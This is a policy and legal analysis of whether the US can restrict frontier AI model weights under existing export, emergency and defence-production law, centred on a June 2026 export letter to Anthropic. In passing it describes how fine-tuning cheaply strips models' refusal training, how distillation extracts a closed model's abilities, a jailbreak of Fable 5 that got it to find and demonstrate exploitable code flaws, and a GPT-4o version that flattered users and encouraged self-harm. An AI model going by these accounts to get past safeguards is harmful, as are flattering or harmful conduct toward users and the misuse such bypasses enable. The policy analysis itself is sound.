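# Whether restricting frontier AI model weights needs new legislation, and whether it needs agreement among countries

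## What model weights are and what restricting them can mean

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence model. During training, an algorithm runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts these billions or trillions of numbers until the model can predict and produce humanlike content. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares the weights to dials, and most of what a model has learned lies in their settings. The weights and the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers combine, together form a complete working copy of the model. Anyone who has both can run the model and change it.

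Some governments want to limit who obtains the weights of the most capable models, mainly because such models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. They must determine whether existing laws let them restrict the transfer and publication of weights or legislatures must pass new ones, and whether one country's restrictions can work if other countries do not adopt the same approach. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, addressed both questions in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It wrote that the United States could act "through existing authorities or by working to establish new authorities", and warned that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not impose similar restrictions.

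A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights to themselves or share them with chosen partners. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) reports that the leading American laboratories have traditionally done this, running the models on their own servers and selling access. Developers of open-weight models post the weights for anyone to download and run. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source," whose standard definition also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined provided one.

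The best open-weight models score slightly below the best closed ones. On 1 September 2026, by Mozilla's count, the four highest-scoring models on a widely used composite of benchmarks had closed weights and the next four had open weights. The average lag was about four months. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites earlier estimates of six to twelve months, so the gap has probably narrowed, though the methods differ. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but not all are. In October 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral had published a model with a trillion weights.

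### How large the files are and what it takes to run them

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, illustrates how much storage model weights need. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion weights and trailed only the strongest closed models of that month, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance. Moonshot stores the weights in a compressed format that uses about half a byte for each, or 1.4 terabytes in total. The download is slightly larger, at about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, and fits on an ordinary two-terabyte hard drive. Downloading it over a one-gigabit connection takes around three and a half hours.

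Running the model is much harder than copying it, because the chips must hold all the weights in fast memory at once. One user ran Kimi K3 on sixteen Nvidia H200 data-centre chips in two linked machines and posted a report on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Each chip held about 103 gigabytes of weights. The server took thirteen minutes to start, and it produced about seventeen tokens (word fragments) a second when serving one person. According to the report, the intended single-machine setup is eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for efficiency.

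So a hobbyist cannot run a model of this size on a home computer, but a company that rents two suitable machines can. Regulators can therefore monitor the chips more easily than the files. The hardware requirement also limits who can misuse the largest models directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that at the frontier this risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors, although smaller users can still reach the model through anyone who hosts it.

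### Five things a government may want to control

People use "restricting weights" for at least five aims, and a rule that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

The least controversial aim is to prevent theft, in which an intruder or a dishonest employee copies closed weights from the developer's servers. The developer and the government both want to prevent this, and the natural tools are security standards and criminal law.

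A private transfer is the delivery of weights to a chosen recipient, such as a foreign cloud company or an overseas subsidiary. Because the sender and recipient are both known, an official can examine the recipient, ask what the weights are for and attach conditions. Governments have long handled sensitive machinery and software this way.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so an official who licenses publication has no customer to vet and must decide whether the model should be public at all. In the United States, that decision raises a constitutional problem because it may amount to a prior restraint, a government ban or licence requirement that applies before someone publishes. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient, with intermediate steps between models that nobody outside the company can use and models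 that anyone can download. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own servers, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

With hosted access, a customer sends requests to a model on someone else's server and receives answers, while the weights stay on the server. The host can watch for misuse or close an account. NTIA included limits on hosted access among the possible restrictions, but a rule written for the transfer of software does not obviously apply to a service. Hosted access matters even to a government that cares only about weights, because a rival can train a new model on a closed model's answers. This technique, called distillation, can give the rival part of the closed model's ability without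 the weights.

The remaining aim is to control domestic use of weights published abroad. NVIDIA (2026) has offered Kimi K3 on its hosting service since August 2026, and Dell's portal for AI models carries Moonshot AI's description of Kimi K3 alongside a compatible Dell server. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers at 15.8%. They add that no central source records where open-weight models end up, because users can run them on any adequate hardware. An export rule does not help here, since nothing leaves the country. A government would need another power, such as one over its own purchasing or over the companies that host the models.

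### Why publication is irreversible

A developer can withdraw a closed-weight model, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but people who already had copies could keep using and sharing them.

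A model's safeguards are also much weaker once someone else has the weights. Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as filters that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, and a person running a private copy can leave them out. Others are behaviors that the developer has trained into the weights, mainly refusing harmful requests. A user can remove these by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a small set of new examples, which changes the weights slightly. If the examples show a model complying where it used to refuse, it learns to comply.

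Removing a model's safety training takes little data or money. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. That model is old and small by current standards, and a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost more. Developers have tried to build safeguards that resist fine-tuning, but other researchers have reversed them with fewer than 100 examples, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the science. Tse and colleagues point out that not every user needs the skill to do this, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

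Closed-weight models have a similar weakness, because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that needed ten examples and cost less than $0.20, and argues that restricting open weights does not solve the underlying problem. That is a fair inference about fine-tuning, but a company that hosts a model can inspect the training examples or stop offering fine-tuning, which it cannot do for a copy of the weights on someone else's server.

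Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better than other safeguards, because the model never learns the material and a few examples will not bring it back. Casper and colleagues report good results for knowledge related to biological weapons, although one attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. It is less clear that filtering can work for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders use overlapping skills. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. For most models, then, publishing the weights means publishing the model without its safeguards. A government that objects needs a legal power to act before publication.

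### The layers of law

Such a power can come from a statute, a regulation or an order to a single company. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 or California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to be open about their safety practices. A regulation is a detailed rule that an agency writes under a statute. The agency can change a regulation much faster than a legislature can change a statute, but it cannot go beyond the powers the statute grants. An agency may also issue an order to a single company. In American export law, this is usually an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs a licence from now on, without a public rulemaking.

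A voluntary arrangement is a promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. Several developers have published frameworks listing the dangerous capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, and notes that companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

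In the United States, the argument over existing law is mostly about export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department maintains the Export Administration Regulations, which include a control list of items that may need a licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The department can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Since October 2022, the United States has used these rules to keep the most powerful AI chips from Chinese companies.

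Export controls also apply within the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's country. A laboratory could therefore need a licence before it shows controlled technology to one of its own researchers who is a foreign national without permanent residence. Frontier developers employ many such people, so a control aimed at foreign rivals can also affect who may work on a model at a US laboratory.

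The legal dispute is about how much the executive can do through regulations, orders to single companies and negotiated promises without new legislation. The US export order of June 2026 tested this in practice.

### A map of the positions

Some people argue that existing law is enough because the export statute is broad and the executive can add weights to the control list or write to the companies concerned. Others want a new statute. They worry that a law designed for goods crossing borders is poorly suited to publication and hosted access, and they think decisions this important need clear limits and a mandate from elected representatives.

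Others think published weights should stay unrestricted, whichever law a government might use, because openness benefits research, competition and defence, and they doubt that the added danger is large enough to justify restrictions. The US government came close to this view in 2024. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that NTIA found the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended building the capacity to monitor and act as capabilities grew. The same paper lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. Scientific American notes, however, that OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models while keeping their most capable ones closed.

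Some argue that control needs agreement among countries, because one developer in one permissive country can publish a comparable model for the whole world. Others reply that one country, or a few, can control enough without wider agreement. They argue that there are few frontier developers and few chip suppliers, and that even a delay of some months may be worth having.

Whether restricting weights needs new legislation is a separate question from whether it needs agreement among countries. Someone may believe that the Commerce Department already has all the powers it needs, but that using them is pointless while Chinese companies publish models four months behind the frontier. Someone else may want a new act of Congress and expect it to work without a treaty.

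## The view that existing US law is enough

People who think the United States can restrict model weights without a new statute point to how much power Congress has already delegated. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports and some high-risk activities of Americans. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, decides licence applications and punishes violations. In 2024, when a bill to strengthen controls on AI models had stalled in Congress, Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis wrote that the administration might not need the bill, since existing rules could already block the sale of models that help people develop or use weapons. A few months later BIS went further and put weights on its control list.

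### What the export regulations cover

The Export Administration Regulations apply to commodities, software and technology. Technology means, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a thing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology.

The deemed export rules cover technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people can't readily read. If weights were object code, a laboratory could let a foreign employee handle them without a licence. BIS avoided this problem in 2025 by listing weights as technology.

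The regulations generally do not cover software or technology that its owner has published, so the case that existing law is enough is much stronger for private transfers than for open release.

An item can be subject to the regulations and still not need a licence. Whether it needs one depends first on the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 entries. Each entry has a code, such as 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. The entry also gives the reasons for control, which determine which destinations require a licence. According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list are designated EAR99. An exporter can usually send an EAR99 item abroad without a licence unless the destination, recipient or intended use is restricted.

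BIS adds an item to the list by publishing a rule, often an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented. Congress does not vote on the addition, although the Congressional Review Act gives it 60 days to disapprove a rule under special procedures. BIS can move quickly. After the chip restrictions of October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to fall just outside the limits. A year later, BIS restricted the modified chips in a rule that took effect a few days after it was announced. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip around the limits again, she would control it "the very next day."

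The 2018 act also requires the executive to keep identifying emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817). Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect American development of it and whether controls would limit its spread. They must also give the public a chance to comment. The Commerce Department must then set controls on those technologies. It may begin with interim controls, including by telling a particular person that an export now needs a licence.

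This provision is among the best evidence for the view. Frontier models are plausibly an emerging technology essential to national security, and Congress foresaw that the department might need to act against one company before writing a general rule. The department cited the provision in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. But the power to impose interim controls applies to technologies that officials have identified through the process, so a company could challenge a letter sent before that step.

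### End-use rules, letters and penalties

BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of how the recipient will use it. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to suspect, that an item will go into making or using missiles, nuclear weapons, or chemical or biological weapons. Similar rules cover some military and military-intelligence uses. These rules would already prohibit a developer from knowingly sending weights to a foreign weapons laboratory without a licence. They are much less useful when the recipient has an ordinary commercial purpose, because the exporter then has no knowledge or suspicion of a restricted use.

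An "is informed" letter fills part of that gap. If BIS sees an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use, it can send a company a letter requiring a licence, whatever the company believed before. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of Nvidia. On 26 August 2022, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send certain chips to China and Russia, because the chips might go to military users. BIS issued its general rule on chips six weeks later. It could follow the same sequence for weights, first sending a letter to each of the few frontier developers and then issuing a public rule.

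Separate rules apply to what Americans do, whether or not they export anything. A US person, which includes a company, needs a licence to "support" certain foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence operations. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist such a programme or operation. Bullock and colleagues report an argument that BIS could use these rules to exercise some control even over open-weight models, since giving a prohibited user access to a model could count as support. BIS would then be regulating the developer's conduct instead of the software, but would still have to show that the developer knew who would benefit.

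A person who wilfully breaks export control rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher, and take away a company's right to export. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for unlicensed shipments, the maximum the statute allowed. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, faced $140 million in combined penalties after it supplied a Chinese military university that was using another name.

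The Cadence case is the closer comparison, because the exports included software and the company's mistake was to ignore signs of who its customer was. Weights may be harder to price, because there is no sale when a developer copies a file to its own foreign office. The company and BIS could then disagree about how to calculate twice the value of the transaction.

### How BIS listed model weights in January 2025

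On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS used these powers to control weights directly. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS relied on the 2018 act and on intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

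Entry 4E091 covered weights from training runs of at least 10^26 operations, meaning single calculations such as additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 33 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13, or 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold.

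Some models above the threshold needed no licence. The entry excluded published weights, so it did not control open-weight models, however much computing was used to train them. It also excluded closed models below a second, moving threshold, the number of operations it took to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model. BIS would determine that number, judging capability by widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt.

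BIS presumably saw little point in restricting a model when anyone could download an equally good one. But the exclusion applied wherever the published model came from, so a Chinese developer could narrow the American control by releasing a better open-weight model. A release like Kimi K3 could have had this effect.

For the weights that remained, BIS (2025) required a licence to send them to any country, including close allies. It would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was not headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in the listed countries could receive weights without an individual licence if they stored them securely and outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. These companies could also give permanent regular employees access to weights without a deemed-export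 licence. The rule did not restrict hosted access.

The storage conditions resembled the security standards that a statute against theft might set. An independent assessor had to confirm each year that the data centre met demanding federal standards. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast information could leave those machines through any connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface. The operator also had to vet staff with unescorted access to the data centre and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

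The rule also applied to weights that had never been in the United States. If a developer abroad trained a large enough model in a data centre using advanced chips subject to BIS export controls, the weights fell under American export law. They stayed covered even if the model was fine-tuned or compressed. A French company that trained in France on such chips would have needed a licence, or an exception, to send its closed weights to another country. Because Nvidia's chips were widely used, the rule gave the United States a claim over many of the world's largest closed models without any treaty.

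BIS did all this without a vote in Congress. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. That political decision did not rest on a finding that the rule was unlawful. The Commerce Department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive," according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

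GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect a year after that announcement, although many accounts date the rescission to it. BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule mainly about chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the deleted provisions included entry 4E091.

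The episode is good evidence that BIS can write and publish a control on closed weights under existing law, but weaker evidence that the control would survive a lawsuit, because no company had to obey it and so none had much reason to sue. A later administration can also easily undo a rule made this way, as happened when officials suspended this one with a press release two days before companies had to comply.

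### The same transfer under the 2025 rule and the law now

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to copy the weights to a foreign subsidiary. If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, the model would have exceeded the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. The company would then have checked whether matching the best published model took more than 2 × 10^26 operations. If so, entry 4E091 would not have applied, and the company could have asked BIS to confirm this before sending the weights.

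If matching the best published model had instead taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the entry would have applied. The company could still have used the exception to send the weights to a subsidiary in Germany or India without an individual licence, as long as the data centre met the security conditions, because the exception depended on where the parent had its headquarters. It could not have used the exception for a subsidiary in Shanghai and would have had to apply for a licence. BIS's presumption of denial also depended on headquarters, so it would not have applied to a subsidiary with an American parent, and officials would have had to judge the application on its merits. The presumption would have applied to an independent Indian company that asked for the same weights.

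Since 19 November 2026 there has been no entry for model weights. The weights are still subject to the regulations because the company has not published them, but they are EAR99 unless another entry describes them. The company can send them to Germany or India without a licence. It can probably also send them to the subsidiary in Shanghai, if the subsidiary is not on a restricted list and the company has no reason to think the weights will serve a weapons programme or military intelligence. It would need a licence to send the subsidiary the advanced chips to run them on.

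BIS could reverse these answers for a single developer by sending it a letter, which would take effect the day it arrived, or for every developer at once by adding a new list entry. Supporters of existing law would say, with some justification, that the United States lacks a general control on closed weights today because officials chose to remove one, and that a new statute would not by itself make officials want to restore it.

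### Emergency powers and foreign technology

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the main alternative to export controls. Once the president declares a national emergency over a threat largely from abroad, the act allows the government to investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Presidents have used it as the sole or main statutory basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act since 1976, according to a count that Bullock and colleagues cite.

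In some ways this power is broader than export control. The Treasury Department, which runs sanctions under the act, already prohibits providing certain cloud-based services to Russia, according to the Harvard Law Review. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could require American laboratories to pass a safety evaluation before selling a model abroad, and foreign developers to meet security standards before selling in the United States. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the act that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who might be training advanced models for malicious cyber activity.

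The main obstacle is the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using IEEPA to regulate the exchange of information or informational materials. Congress wrote it to protect materials such as books, films and recordings, and it applies regardless of format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it in blocking the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

Whether weights are informational material is unsettled. People can't read them like a book and mainly use them to make a computer do something, and both facts favour the government. But weights are also a file of numbers that encodes much of what the model learned from human writing. Bullock and colleagues leave the question open. Harvard Law Review says an emergency order on model access would have an even weaker legal basis than an export control. It also notes that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed"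 letter.

President Trump issued Executive Order 13873 under the same act in 2019. The order declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information and communications systems, and it lets the Commerce Department block certain transactions involving their technology. In 2024 the department used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

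The order is badly suited to keeping American weights in the country because, as Harvard Law Review observes, it targets imports. It may be more useful against the use of Chinese open-weight models inside the United States, which export controls cannot address. The department could try to stop American companies from hosting a named developer's models. It would have more difficulty stopping use by people who had already downloaded the weights for free. Because the order rests on IEEPA, a challenger could again invoke the Berman Amendment.

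### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to help the government get what it needed from industry. The Act came closest to regulating model weights in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order that used its power to demand information. The order required developers of powerful models to report on their training runs, safety test results, who possessed the weights and how they were protected. The Act allowed the government to require these reports without new legislation, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

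Restrictions would be harder to base on the Defense Production Act. The act lets the government direct companies to fill certain orders first and allocate scarce materials and services. In theory, the government could reserve advanced chips for developers who agreed to keep their weights secure. Bullock and colleagues call this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, and note that no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Frontier developers could use this to agree on common security standards, or on which models none of them would publish, but the government could not compel them to join.

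The act also expires unless Congress renews it. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, so an administration that relied on the act to avoid going to Congress would still need Congress to renew it every few years.

### The Institute for Law & AI's ranking

Bullock and colleagues judged the Defense Production Act likely to be the most useful of these powers, followed by export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's power to protect consumers from unfair or deceptive practices. For a government that cares mainly about weights, export controls should rank first. The institute's ranking covers a wider programme that includes tracking chips and monitoring training, and in July 2024 the government was already using the Defense Production Act to require developers to report. The memorandum predicted that BIS would soon find new uses for export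 controls, and the AI Diffusion Rule followed within six months.

Funding conditions deserve more attention than fourth place, because they could apply to publication. Bullock and colleagues describe a clause in federal contracts that would forbid a contractor to publish a sufficiently advanced model until reviewers had judged it safe. A developer could avoid the clause by refusing government work. To make that harder, the government could also forbid its contractors to do business with developers who had not accepted the terms, a step Bullock and colleagues consider novel but likely to hold up in court. They think the Federal Trade Commission is unlikely to license models, since its experience is in consumer protection and not national security.

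In the memorandum, Bullock and colleagues also consider whether existing powers are enough to create a comprehensive system in which the government tracks and licenses chips and the creation and dissemination of frontier models. They write that "the short answer" is no. They add that, in the vast majority of cases, the executive should not create a licensing programme for a transformative technology without any input from Congress.

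Someone who wants only to stop closed weights from going to China can accept that concession and still think existing law is enough, because BIS has written such a control before. The concession is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to require licenses for frontier models within the United States. If one American company gives its weights to another, and no foreign person gains access, there is no export for BIS to license.

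## What happened when the US executive acted without a new law in 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the American developer Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models, both of which had closed weights. The department acted without a new statute, a public rule or an entry on the control list, and it withdrew the requirement 18 days later. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes the episode as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is therefore the best evidence of what the executive can do to a frontier developer under existing law.

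### From the letter to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release of Fable 5 several times and that officials had not objected.

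On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called the government that night or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still available when the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

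Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter. A foreign person here is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so the requirement applied to a hospital in Britain, a foreign student in Boston and some of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m., it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

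Two weeks of meetings followed. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on a list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day.

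By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint research, although no statute required the classifier or these commitments.

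### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers found one. They disagree about how dangerous it was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, publicly gave the government's side, saying the jailbreak defeated the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials said much the same in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

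Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a much more ordinary technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks and reported that GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

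Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The news outlet Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

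The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question, but most of it comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Bracy writes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged the government to lift the restrictions.

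The government's better argument is about the underlying model more than the particular vulnerabilities. An administration official told Axios that other models did not match Mythos, and a gap in a stronger model's safeguards could expose more than the same gap in a weaker model's. Anthropic answered that this technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that nobody had yet found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of harmful abilities.

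### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One was the power in the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets the Commerce Department send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

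Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but the letter applied to foreign persons everywhere. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Lutnick cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. That risk is a reason to keep the models from those services, but it doesn't obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian law firm. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

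The government could reply that a foreign intelligence service would hide behind a customer in a third country, so only a worldwide rule would stop it. This argument is reasonable for weights, since anyone who receives a copy can pass it on. It is weaker for hosted access, because the company can monitor and close accounts, and an intelligence service could also hide behind an American customer.

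The other provision raises a question of procedure. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight models still in public use, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

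Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. That may be right about letters in general, but it does not settle whether officials must complete the 2018 act's process before imposing interim controls. If a court held that they must, the government would have to defend the letter under section 744.22 alone, where the worldwide scope is hardest to justify.

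Kessler also said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments. Anthropic had already written on 30 June that researchers from the centre had tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If they did agree, the case for the letter is harder to understand.

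### Whether hosted access is an export

Even if a model is controlled technology, the department can require an export licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer. Anthropic's customers received answers but no weights. If sending answers is not an export, the letter could not lawfully have stopped foreign customers from using Fable 5.

A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, so the question depends on what counts as a "release". Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

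BIS has treated cloud services similarly. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on the BIS website and that companies have relied widely on them. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, but a bill that has passed only one chamber is weak evidence of what an older statute means. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they show how BIS understood its own rules.

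One argument for the government is that hosted access gives away part of the technology because customers can use it for distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, extract abilities from its models this way. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code. The deemed-export rule does not treat handing over object code as a release, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make answering a question a release.

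The comparison is imperfect because reconstructing source code is difficult and inefficient, while Anthropic says that laboratories have distilled its models. But distillation takes a huge number of requests, so the risk would be a reason to control access for customers who send that many, not for a student who asks for help with an essay.

Rozenshtein raises another theory, that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The export regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and some software and equipment for cyberattacks may be among those items. If a model explains to a foreign customer how to build such a tool, the company has released that information, even if it has not released the model. This theory avoids the main difficulty with "release", so it is probably the government's best argument.

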